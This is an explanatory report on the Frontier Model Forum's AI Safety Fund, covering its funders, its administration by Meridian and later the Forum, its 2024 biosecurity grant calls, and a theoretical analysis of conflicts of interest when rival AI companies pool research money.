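# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and Its Biosecurity Grants

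## What the fund is, who paid for it and who has run it

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10 million that pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including the risk that someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon. Four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic partners set it up in October 2023. The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran it until 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, has managed the money since then.

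The Forum is a few months older than the fund. The same four companies founded it in July 2023 to promote the responsible development of what they call frontier models, as McKay reported in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Forum falls in the US tax category for trade associations, and its members fund it. Its first tax return, reproduced on the filings website Siviq, shows $2.0 million in membership dues from July 2023 to June 2024. Each voting member appoints one director to the board. Much of the Forum's own work happens in workstreams that bring together staff of the member firms. The Forum lists five, including one on biology called AI-Bio.

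### Why AI developers pay for research on biological misuse

The four companies' joint launch announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), does not mention biology, so their reasons for funding biosecurity work must be inferred. Developers train large language models on a great deal of published science, and the models can answer questions about laboratory work. Most of those answers help students and researchers, but some could help an untrained person grow or alter a dangerous pathogen. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much it could help such a person, and a software company would struggle to find out alone because the testing requires virologists and laboratories. In the announcement, the companies describe the fund's main purpose as supporting new ways to test models for "potentially dangerous capabilities". A year later, UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call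 Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024), a notice to the university's researchers, listed biosecurity and cybersecurity as the fund's two areas of focus.

The companies also had political and commercial reasons to pay for the fund. Earlier in 2023 they had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for third parties to find and report weaknesses in their systems, and they presented the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. The AI Safety Fund's old homepage, which survives as a copy on an unrelated website, also mentions the need to "build public trust". A further motive seems likely, though neither text states it explicitly. If an attacker made a pathogen with the help of any one company's model, every developer would probably face public anger and new laws, so each has some reason to pay for research on its rivals' models too.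 But all four companies would also welcome a study that found little biological danger, because one that found a large danger could delay a product or give legislators a case for strict rules.

### The terms

That preference creates a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone who pays for, selects or carries out research stands to gain or lose from its result. The term does not imply misconduct. A scrupulous funder can have one, and a researcher can take that funder's money and still report the results accurately.

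The AI Safety Fund pools money from several contributors and distributes it through one process, so no single contributor is a researcher's only funder. The contributors include direct competitors, which is the main reason to think that the fund's grants might differ from a grant by OpenAI or Google alone.

In the biosecurity work, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models, such as a few hundred questions about virology. Uplift is how much AI help improves a person's performance on a task. To measure it, researchers can compare a group that does the task with ordinary internet access to a group that also has an AI model. If 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points. A benchmark is much cheaper to run than a trial with people, but a high score does not guarantee uplift, because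 a novice may not know what to ask or may get a correct answer and be unable to carry it out by hand.

### From the launch to the change of manager

The companies announced the fund on 25 October 2023. The same day, they named Chris Meserole the Forum's first executive director. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The companies put the initial funding at "over $10 million" and said the fund would support independent researchers around the world at universities, research institutions and startups.

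Four philanthropic partners joined them. Two were individuals, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, and two were foundations, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, one of the four companies. Later lists of contributors replace his name with that of Schmidt Sciences, his philanthropic organisation. Tallinn is an Estonian billionaire best known as one of the engineers behind Skype.

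The announced total included money that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the announcement. The version on the Forum's own site, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, lacks this footnote and a sentence in which the companies said they expected "additional contributions from other partners". Two years later, the Forum still gave the size of the fund as over $10 million and named the same contributors, except that it listed Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt. It introduced the philanthropic names with "such as", so there may have been others, but the published total gives no sign that the fund grew much.

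The companies chose Meridian to run the fund. Meridian is a nonprofit consultancy, founded in 1997, that had worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. An advisory committee was to support it, made up of people from AI companies, people from outside the industry and people with grantmaking experience. A news report from the time, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, noted that the Forum had not named the committee's members.

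The name Meridian covers two legal bodies, the Meridian Institute and Meridian Prime. The launch announcement lists the Meridian Institute as administrator, while Meridian's own notice, as copied by the grants directory Granted AI, lists Meridian Prime and says that it would work "in partnership with the Frontier Model Forum". According to the nonprofit directory Cause IQ, Meridian Prime is a charity that dates from 2022 and is a subordinate organisation. For the 2021 fiscal year, it filed only the postcard-sized return that the US tax authority accepts from very small nonprofits. The Forum used the two names interchangeably. Its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes Meridian Prime as the fund's "independent administrator" near the top and gives the Meridian Institute the same role further down.

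The first round of grants came with that April update. A second call for proposals followed in late 2024. UC Santa Cruz told its researchers the deadline was 20 January 2024, but its notice is from December 2024, so the deadline must have been in January 2025.

Meridian ran out of money before the results of the second round were public. The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it faced a "financial crisis", which it attributed to a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for American nonprofits. The board's chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy shifts had worsened an already difficult financial position. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, finish or transfer its projects over four months and close by the end of September 2025. Its failure was unrelated to the AI Safety Fund, which was one project in a much larger business. The notice does not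 mention the fund or suggest a dispute with the Forum or any AI company. Impala's *Meridian Institute*, a profile on a site that compiles data about nonprofits, puts the organisation's revenue at $38.1 million for the 2024 filing year, against an operating budget of $38.6 million.

The Forum dates Meridian's announcement to June 2025, a month later than the date on the notice, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the order of events. According to the fund's old homepage, the Forum would take over management and announce the results of the latest grant cycle. The Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" was described there as a recommendation, which is odd because the fund had until then advertised an independent administrator. How the change affects the fund's independence depends on the fund's rules. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which the Forum published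 in December 2025, lists eleven grantees, with more than $5 million between them.

The Frontier Model Forum has assigned the fund's remaining money to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, according to *AI Safety Fund*, its current page about the fund. The page does not state how much remains, which bottlenecks the Forum means, or whether there will be another open competition. The quoted description would fit either a series of small commissions on questions the Forum picks or a third call for proposals on narrower topics.

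### Who gave how much

The Forum has published the names of the contributors and a rounded total, but no breakdown. Its own pages therefore don't show whether the four companies supplied nearly all of the money or less than half of it, or whether a single company supplied most of it. This is a significant gap because the fund's claim to independence rests partly on its mix of donors.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the 2024 filing of the nonprofit that oversees the company, lists a payment of $1,000,000 to Meridian Prime for the "AI Safety Fund". It was the largest of the nonprofit's grants that year, which totaled $7.6 million. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page from a fundraising directory, lists the nonprofit's grants over several years and includes Meridian Prime only once. If the $1,000,000 was OpenAI's whole contribution, it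 gave at most a tenth of the pool, and the other seven contributors gave at least $9 million. An equal split of $10 million among the eight would have been $1.25 million each. However, the return covers only the nonprofit, so it would not show a payment from OpenAI's commercial arm.

The other three companies have no general duty to publish gifts of this kind. American private foundations must list their grants in their annual returns, so any grants by McGovern and Packard should appear there.

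In its filing for its first fiscal year, which includes the launch, the Forum reported no contributions received, no grants paid, and year-end total assets of about $1.0 million, a tenth of the fund's announced size. The pool therefore did not pass through the Forum's accounts at the start, even though its *Year in Review* for 2023 describes the $10 million as an investment that "we" announced. OpenAI's payment went directly to Meridian Prime, and the other contributors' payments presumably did too.

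Meridian Prime's accounts are consistent with that picture but don't prove it. The charity, which had once filed a postcard, later reported revenue of $13.1 million and assets of $13.2 million, according to Holdings' *Meridian Prime Inc*, another nonprofit profile. The AI Safety Fund may have contributed to the increase, but Meridian Prime had other supporters, including the Rockefeller Foundation, and Impala does not separate their money from the fund's. According to Impala's profile of the charity, no funder supplied half or more of its revenue, which would cap any one contributor at roughly $6.5 million for that year. ChatGPT wrote the summary containing that claim, so the claim deserves only modest weight.

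None of these figures shows how much Meridian transferred when it closed. A mid-2025 transfer would fall in the Forum's fiscal year ending June 2025 or the next one, and its size would indicate roughly how much the Forum has had to spend at its own discretion.

### The question that the fund raises

Readers have good reason to be wary when a company pays for a study of its own product's dangers. The AI Safety Fund instead draws its money from four competing companies and from philanthropic donors. It is unclear whether this reduces the conflict of interest or only spreads it among more funders.

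Part of the answer is theoretical and depends on which of the rivals' interests should cancel out when they pay together and which they share. The fund's written rules determine, at least on paper, who may choose projects and who controls publication. The evidence of how it works in practice comes from the grants themselves and from a laboratory trial of AI help in biology that the Forum partly paid for. This record is short, and a funder's influence can take decades to discover, so the history of other industries that pooled their research money is also useful. Statistical studies, mostly from fields far from AI, have examined whether results tend to favour whoever paid for them. Comparing the AI Safety Fund with other funds that pay for similar research under different arrangements gives some sense of which of its weaknesses come from pooling and which come from the way the companies set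 it up.

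## What pooling can and cannot change in theory

A company that pays for outside research can influence it at several points between the first idea and the published paper. Sharing the cost with rivals changes that influence a lot at some points and very little at others. The payoffs, prices and probabilities in the worked examples are invented for illustration and are not estimates for the AI Safety Fund.

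### Where a payer can influence research

Funders can influence research from the start by choosing its topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research on other causes of a harm to which its own product contributes. One example is Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity and obesity. An AI developer could do much the same by funding studies of how attackers might buy DNA but not studies of what its model would tell them.

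A funder can also bias a field through its choice of grantees, even if every one of them is honest. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Other researchers measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Drug companies didn't have to change anyone's mind, because they could fund researchers who already favoured the quicker method. When one of its early champions found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they kept funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels. A large randomised trial later showed that the drugs made patients more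 likely to die.

Holman and Bruner then simulated communities of 20 researchers choosing between a treatment that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each researcher's method made the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they were. Industry paid for extra experiments by researchers whose methods made the worse treatment look better than it was, and newcomers tended to copy the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappears if everyone uses the same method, because industry then can't choose whom to fund by method. Research on AI and biology uses several methods, and benchmarks, trials with novices and expert interviews can give quite different impressions of the same model.

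A funder can also influence results through study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare research on the benefits of Meta's platforms, some of which used a lenient statistical threshold, with a collaboration on possible harms to the 2020 US election, which applied stricter corrections. Under those corrections, an apparent 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not statistically significant. The number of participants in an uplift trial matters in a similar way. The ten-point uplift in the earlier example would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with 100 novices in each group, but would pass it easily with 400. A funder that pays only for small trials could therefore collect a series of "no significant uplift" results without anyone misreporting anything.

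A researcher who wants to test a model before its release, or with its refusals switched off, needs the developer's cooperation. In the election collaboration, the academic leads already had ties to Meta, and the company had to approve every experimental design. The observer assigned to oversee the project called this "independence by permission".

At the end of a project, the funder may be able to delay or stop publication, or withdraw after an early look at the results. The researcher also has to think about the next grant, and no contract can remove the hope of getting one. Cohen, Zeller and colleagues note in *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* that even unconditional funding can shape what people study, because recipients feel obliged to the funder, know its priorities or hope for more money.

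### Firm-specific and shared interests

Whether rivals' influences cancel out depends on whether their interests in a finding are firm-specific or shared. A firm-specific interest is what one company gains or loses relative to its rivals. For example, a developer may lose customers to its rivals if a study shows that its model gives far more help with a pathogen than theirs do. A shared interest is what all the contributing companies gain or lose together, most obviously when a finding persuades legislators to regulate the whole industry.

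Much of the criticism of industry-funded AI research concerns the interest that companies share in delaying regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the companies regulation would affect conduct and fund much of the research it would be based on, and that a powerful industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. This shared interest can also align with each company's interest in competing with its rivals. A policy manager at a nonprofit, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), said that AI companies have business incentives to make their models look "extremely robust". A model that looks robust wins customers from rivals and makes new laws seem less urgent.

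The developers' shared interest need not conflict with accurate findings, though, because each also has reason to fear an attack that used any company's model. Whether that fear outweighs the fear of regulation probably varies by study.

### A simple model

Suppose that several firms contribute to a pool. Call firm i's own stake in a finding r_i, the stake that all of them share c, and firm i's weight in the pool's decisions w_i, with the weights adding up to one. Then:

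pool's stake = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) + c

A firm that pays alone has a stake of r_i + c. If that stake is negative, the firm would rather the finding did not appear.

If four firms have equal weights in the pool, and a finding harms one of them by 8 and benefits each of its three rivals by 2, the pool's stake is (−8 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = −0.5. The embarrassed firm would have had a strong reason to avoid the study, but the pool has hardly any. If a finding instead invites regulation that harms every firm by 5, the pool's stake is −5, the same as each firm's own. Many real findings would both embarrass one firm and invite regulation that harms them all.

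| Illustrative finding | Hit firm paying alone | A rival paying alone | Pool, equal weights | Pool, any member can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts one firm, helps three | −8 | +2 | −0.5 | −8 |
| Invites regulation of all | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Does both | −13 | −3 | −5.5 | −13 |

The table also shows that a company's rivals would each be more willing than the pool to fund a study that embarrasses that company, although their enthusiasm is also a bias.

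Each member's share of influence matters as much as the number of members. If the embarrassed firm holds 70% of the influence and the others 10% each, the pool's stake in the first finding falls from −0.5 to −5. Influence need not be proportional to money contributed, and for the AI Safety Fund even the split of the money is unpublished.

The model treats each finding as a separate event, which probably makes the pool look better than it is. Suppose the same four firms consider four studies, each of which would embarrass a different member. If all four go forward, every firm loses 8 once and gains 2 three times, a net loss of 2. All of them would do better if the pool never singled out a member's model, and they could keep to that understanding without writing it down. The understanding would break down if each rival gained more than about 2.7 per study, because every firm would then benefit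 from letting all four go forward.

A committee also has to judge a proposal before it knows what the research will find, so it can only weigh the expected stakes. Its members may guess wrongly or care about more than money.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which several payers with conflicting aims try to influence one agent who acts for all of them. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) says that payers who act collectively can be treated "as a single entity", which is the assumption behind adding up the stakes. The paper mainly studies payers who act separately. Each announces a reward that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds only to the total. A payer can therefore offset the others' offers before adding its own.

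Research grants do not fit this model neatly, because a respectable grant does not pay more for a welcome result. But the hope of another grant can work like such a reward. If four companies fund a researcher separately, their conflicting wishes about one another's models may partly cancel without any pool, while their shared wish for reassuring results adds up. So some of the effect that a supporter of the AI Safety Fund might credit to the common account comes from having rivals among the payers. Bernheim and Whinston also prove that separate payers induce the resulting action, whatever it is, at the lowest total cost. They call this efficient, but it is efficient from the payers' point of view, and the public might not like the action.

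### Vetoes, formal and informal

The averaging works only if the members accept being outvoted. If any member can block a project, the pool is as cautious as its worst-hit member, and the −0.5 in the example goes back to −8. Under a simple majority vote, the three rivals would fund the study over the fourth firm's objection.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a closely related problem. They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging the action worthwhile, and the N judgments are independent, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, a single person would err about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one errs is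 about half. They point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can spoil a project. If each of four firms independently objects to 20% of proposals, at least one objects to 59% of them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning members consider, before blocking something, that they may simply be the most pessimistic in the group. This helps with honest mistakes. But a firm that blocks a study because it expects to lose sales has made no mistake, so the advice gives it no reason to stop.

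Even if a fund abolishes formal vetoes, a member can still have one in practice by threatening to stop contributing, at least if the others need its money. Vetoes over access are harder to remove, because four companies that put their money in one account each still control their own models. If a project needs special access to one developer's system, that developer can refuse regardless of what the committee decides, and its stake is then the full −8 of a firm acting alone. Pooling money does little to change this unless the members also promise access in advance.

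### What companies will pay for only together

The best argument for a pool is that it can pay for worthwhile studies that no firm would fund alone, which has little to do with bias. Suppose a study costs $1.0 million and is worth $0.4 million to each of four firms, perhaps because it gives them a better way to test models. The study is worth doing because its total value is $1.6 million, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose $0.6 million. Each firm would rather wait for another to pay and then read the paper, which economists call free-riding. If the four split the cost equally, each pays $0.25 million and comes out $0.15 million ahead.

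Three firms could just cover the cost without the fourth, at $0.33 million each. The fourth would then get the full $0.4 million of value without paying, so each firm has a reason to hope the other three will pay. A standing fund helps because firms commit their money before anyone knows which study is coming.

Firms could also solve this without a standing fund. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies bidders who each name a payment for every action another party might take. When everyone has complete information, one plausible class of outcomes always includes the efficient action. In the example, each firm could pledge $0.25 million on condition that the study goes ahead. But firms seldom know what a safety study is worth to their competitors, and negotiating each study separately would be slow.

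The free-rider argument also has a limit, which follows from the first half of the model. Suppose the same study has a 10% chance of a finding that leads to regulation costing each firm $5 million. The expected cost is $0.5 million per firm, more than the $0.4 million benefit, so the four would decline the study even if it were free. A pool can therefore increase the supply of research that all its members want, such as shared testing methods, but not of research that none of them wants, though outsiders may want both.

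### One committee in place of several payers

A pool might even reduce the amount of unwelcome research. If four funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing an unusual proposal, the formula from Bostrom and colleagues gives a 59% chance that at least one will back it. If the four instead leave the decision to one committee that is as likely to approve the proposal as each funder was, the chance of funding falls to 20%. If the committee needs all four members to agree, and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, it falls to 0.16%.

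Armstrong (2016), in a reply to the paper on the unilateralist's curse, explains why having several independent judges can be good. A drug researcher whose screening flags a promising molecule should usually send it forward even if the same test hints at side effects, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Innovation also depends on people who pursue ideas that the majority thinks are worthless, though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. Research grants are similar to drug screening because colleagues and reviewers can still reject a bad result after a funder has paid for it.

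This argument has an exception in biosecurity. If a proposal is to develop and publish a way to make a virus spread more easily, nobody can take the result back. A 59% chance that at least one of four funders approves it is far too high, so one careful committee is safer than four. But the same committee would also review harmless proposals that are awkward for the companies, and it can be hard to tell whether it rejected a proposal because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

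The 59% figure also depends heavily on the companies deciding independently. Four companies that all fear the same law will tend to turn down the same proposals. If their decisions always matched, a researcher would have no better odds with four funders than with one, and would lose nothing if they merged. Pooling should therefore reduce a researcher's options less when the companies refuse because of a shared interest than when each refuses for its own reasons.

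Supporters of pooling can reply that a company may join a fund and keep making its own grants. The pool is then a fifth possible funder, and the chance that at least one says yes rises from 59% to 67%. This reply depends on what the companies do with their own grant budgets after they join. If the pool replaces those budgets, it also makes the next grant more valuable to the researcher, because displeasing one committee would close off all four companies' money.

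### Outside administrators and philanthropic money

Writers on the ethics of industry funding disagree about whether researchers should take it at all. *What principles should guide interactions*, a review of guidance on research with the food industry, found that some texts reject all commercial funding, others accept it through an independent intermediary, and others encourage direct relationships. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* favours independent administration of industry payments. *Moral jeopardy, conflicts of interest and the integrity of public health research* is more critical of industry money and suggests that researchers assess the risks of accepting it and adopt ethical codes. Conrad and Becker (2011), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, instead look for criteria to judge a study's quality regardless of why it was done.

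Judging each study on its quality is fair to the individual researcher and would catch sloppy or dishonest work. It would miss the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe, because every study in their simulation is honest and the bias comes from which ones get funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want stronger safeguards but oppose completely separating industry and academia, partly because companies have data that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

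An outside administrator could help with selection, because in the model it shifts weight from the firms to someone with little stake in the finding. Evidence that such a change can matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had an independent agency repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a reading, and the plants they audited cut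 their pollution.

This is good evidence that how an evaluator is paid can affect honesty, but weak evidence for pooling itself. The changes were introduced together, so the effect of the central pool cannot be separated from the effects of random assignment or repeat measurements. Checking a scientific conclusion is also harder than measuring the same chimney twice. A fund that copied only the central pool would leave out the parts that make a false report risky.

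An administrator has interests too, because it may want its contract renewed. Cohen and colleagues, who were looking for an acceptable way to use tobacco money, set two relevant conditions. The administering body must not depend solely on the industry for its existence, and the companies must have no influence on the choice of grants. They add that contributors who dislike the results may stop paying, and that a fixed term of, say, five years reduces this risk. Meridian probably met the first condition because it had many other clients, whereas the Forum depends on its members' dues.

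Philanthropic donors can reduce the shared stake, which pooling among companies cannot do. If a finding is worth −5 to each company and 0 to the donors, giving the donors half the weight in decisions changes the pool's stake from −5 to −2.5. The stake stays at −5 if the donors contribute half the money but have no influence over decisions, or if a company holds a veto.

Assuming that philanthropic donors have a stake of zero is generous, given Eric Schmidt's past at Google. Donors without such ties also have their own views. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, recommends philanthropic money because it can be fully independent of the AI companies, but warns that AI safety donors hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk. If these donors have a stake of +3 in alarming results, the pool's stake in the example moves closer to zero, from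 −2.5 to −1, but a committee of people with opposite biases may choose projects that nobody objects to.

Philanthropists can also repeat the companies' choices without meaning to. Holman and Bruner added an independent funder to their simulation and had it support the most productive researchers. This made the community less accurate, because industry funding had already made the researchers that companies preferred more productive, and the new funder rewarded them again. When the independent funder ignored work that industry had paid for, accuracy improved significantly. A philanthropy that contributes to a joint pool and accepts its list of grantees cannot make that correction.

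## What the fund's written rules say about independence

Meridian set out most of the AI Safety Fund's rules in the calls for proposals it issued at the end of 2024. These documents show what the fund promised applicants, which may differ from how it treated them.

### The 2024 biosecurity call

Meridian opened its biosecurity competition on 18 November 2024 and took proposals until 20 January 2025. Meridian Prime's request for proposals (*RFP*, 2024) offered each project between $350,000 and $600,000 and required it to finish within a year. Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. Meridian hoped to fund eight to ten projects across this competition and a parallel one on cybersecurity, which would total between $2.8 million and $6.0 million.

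The call suggested six topics and left room for others:

- *Evaluations for evasion and obfuscation*: whether a model could help someone hide misuse from normal oversight.
- *Biodesign tools risk assessment*: whether language models add to the risks of specialised software for biological design.
- *Research assistant capability evaluation*: how far a model's ordinary help with research could also serve misuse.
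- *Pathogen acquisition evals*: whether a model could weaken the controls on access to dangerous pathogens.
- *Unlearning hazardous information from model weights*: how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that users cannot bring it back.
- *Tamper resistance for open-weight models*: how to build safeguards that survive when people modify a model they have downloaded.

The first four topics concern measuring danger, and a bad result on any of them could alarm legislators about the whole industry. Companies that wanted only reassurance would be unlikely to fund such research, so the list counts in the fund's favour. But the call covered only technical research, which seems to exclude studies of whether developers keep their safety commitments or of which laws would work. None of the topics involves comparing companies' safeguards, which fits the worry that rivals who fund research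 together will avoid singling out one of their own. This is weak evidence, though, because anyone with a benchmark can run it on several companies' models and compare the scores.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, also had a small part in setting the scope, because the call links to its website for the definition of "frontier AI models". The definition, which also appears in the Forum's *Our mission*, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. This is broad enough to do little harm to the fund's independence, and the biosecurity call also admitted research on biological design tools.

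Meridian listed eight criteria for judging proposals: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Several encouraged openness. Applicants had to explain how other scientists would check their findings and justify any limit on public access to the finished work. The ethics criterion required a plan for handling security-sensitive results, including unexpected ones. Meridian judged technical qualifications by degrees, publications and track record, but would consider newcomers with an especially promising project.

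None of the criteria concerns whether the funders would like the result. Impact, which includes the "potential for implementation in real-world settings", probably leaves the most room for their preferences. AI developers are often the only people who can implement a safety measure, so a reviewer could reasonably ask what developers would want. The call gives no weights for the criteria and does not name the evaluators. A footer left over from a May 2024 draft refers to "terms of reference" for what looks like a technical review, so Meridian had probably begun to write rules for its reviewers, but the call does not include them.

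### The promise of independence and the two missing documents

In the call, Meridian Prime describes the fund as "independent of its funders" and promises that critical views of them "will not preclude" an award. This promise was a standard term of the second round, since nearly the same two sentences appear in Meridian Prime's *RFPs* (2024) for cybersecurity and for research on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy).

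The promise that criticism "will not preclude" funding means only that criticising Google or OpenAI does not automatically disqualify an applicant. This is useful because a company choosing its own grantees might well pass over its critics, but the fund could still count the criticism against them. The promise also does not protect a proposal from a researcher on good terms with the companies whose experiment would probably embarrass them. The statement that the fund is independent comes with no mechanism to ensure it, such as a ban on company employees voting on grants.

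The mechanism may have been in the fund's conflict-of-interest policy or its grant agreement. Applicants had to meet the policy and confirm that they could sign the agreement. The calls link to both documents on the fund's old website, but neither link opened in late 2026, and searches found no other copy. Because the calls made meeting the policy a condition of eligibility, it presumably covered applicants' conflicts, such as working for one of the contributing companies. It is unclear whether it also covered reviewers and committee members, whose conflicts matter more for independence.

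The grant agreement would answer most of the questions about publication, such as whether the manager could see a draft beforehand, how long it could delay publication, who owned the data and on what grounds it could end a grant early. The terms were not secret, because every applicant had to review them. More than 100 teams applied in the second round, some of them from universities, and university contract offices often refuse terms that let a funder suppress results. Such terms are therefore unlikely, but a right to ask for a delay is quite possible and would be defensible in biosecurity.

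### The rule about deployed models

In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published an update from Meridian that limited grants to research on "deployed versions" of state-of-the-art models, meaning versions that a company has put into use, usually by releasing them to customers. Meridian gave no reason for the rule. It may have wanted results that applied to models the public could use, or to avoid negotiating special access with each company.

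The rule leaves out models that a company is still preparing for release, and probably experimental versions that only its own staff can run. It also seems to leave out versions with refusals switched off, which are important for measuring biological risk. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses to answer 90% of them. A researcher testing the deployed version would get a score of about 6%. That score accurately describes what an ordinary user gets, but greatly understates what someone could get by defeating the safeguards.

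A study of a deployed model also comes too late to inform the decision to release it. If the result is alarming, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

The rule does help independence in one way, because a researcher who studies a public model can often use an ordinary account and needs no special permission from the developer. This weakens the veto that each company would otherwise have over access, but it also excludes the studies that most need special access. A company could still block some research by closing an account used to send hundreds of questions about viruses.

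Meridian worded the rule differently in different calls. The cybersecurity and agent calls require projects to focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions", but the biosecurity call does not include that phrase. Two of the suggested biosecurity topics, unlearning and tamper resistance, require researchers to alter a model's internals, which would fit poorly with a strict reading of the April rule. Meridian may have relaxed the rule for biology on purpose or left the phrase out by mistake.

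### The advisory committee

At the launch, the companies promised an advisory committee made up of their own experts, outsiders and grantmakers. The Frontier Model Forum did not say how many seats each group would have, whether the committee would vote on grants or only advise, or whether a company's employee would leave the room when the committee discussed that company's model.

The committee's only specific task in the April 2024 update is to guide decisions about further ways of sharing the funded research. This is a modest role, but it does involve publicity for the results. The 2024 calls refer to "grant evaluators" and do not mention a committee.

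Searches have found no list of the committee's members, though the fund's old website may once have had one. Without a list, outsiders can't now check how many members worked for the companies, or even confirm that the committee met.

The Forum also promised an advisory board of its own, separate from the fund's committee. *Our purpose*, from the Forum's founding in July 2023, describes a board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" that would help guide the Forum's strategy. The companies repeated the promise in October. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists its directors but no advisory board, and does not mention the fund's committee.

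### Channels of influence under the 2024 rules

The table shows how the second round's published terms apply at each point where a funder can influence research. "Unknown" means the answer is probably in the conflict-of-interest policy or the grant agreement.

| Channel | Relevant terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topics | Six suggestions, others welcome; no account of who wrote the list | Left open |
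| Excluding critics | Critical views of funders do not bar an award | Covered by a rule |
| Choosing among eligible proposals | Eight criteria without weights; unnamed evaluators | Left open |
| Reviewers' own conflicts | A policy that applicants must meet; its reach over reviewers unclear | Unknown |
| Study design | Limits on budget and duration | Left open |
| Access to models | No promise of access from the companies | Left open |
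| Delaying or blocking publication | Preference for open release; special handling of sensitive findings | Unknown |
| Ending a grant early | Proposals must include milestones | Unknown |
| Hope of another grant | No term | Left open |

The choice of grantees deserves the most attention, because it can bias a field even when every researcher is honest. Meridian gave the first round of grants to "solicited grantees", meaning people it had invited, so outsiders had no open competition to examine. In the second round, 11 projects won out of more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but its announcement doesn't describe the losing proposals. The published record would look the same even if reviewers had rejected some of them only for being awkward.

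The calls reduce this danger a little by allowing Meridian, with an applicant's permission, to pass a particularly strong proposal to other philanthropists. A funder with no AI company behind it could then consider a rejected team's proposal, but only if the fund's own reviewers had rated it highly.

The limits on budget and time affect study design even when no one interferes in a particular project. For a trial with 400 novices in each of two groups, as in the earlier example, $600,000 comes to $750 per participant, which might pay for an online exercise but not for weeks of supervised laboratory work. The second-round terms therefore favoured benchmarks and small trials, probably because a fund of this size wanted to support more than a handful of projects.

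Independence in publication is harder to judge, because the risk of misuse can be a good reason to withhold a biosecurity finding or an excuse for doing so. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that one benchmark built with the fund's money was awaiting an information-hazard review, which checks before publication whether a finding could help someone cause harm. The Forum did not say who was carrying out the review. The delay does little damage to credibility if the reviewer has no stake in the companies, but if the companies' own association decides, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting the public or its members.

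The fund does not seem to have become the only source of industry money for researchers hoping for another grant. AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* reports that OpenAI also gave research grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars to more than a dozen universities in 2024. At least one contributor therefore kept its own grant programme after joining the fund, and a researcher who displeased the fund could still apply there.

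### The fund under the Forum's management

When Meridian, an outside nonprofit, closed for financial reasons in 2025, control of the fund passed to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the companies run. The fund's page on the Forum's website previously described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The page now says that the Forum manages the fund directly. Both versions describe the research itself as independent.

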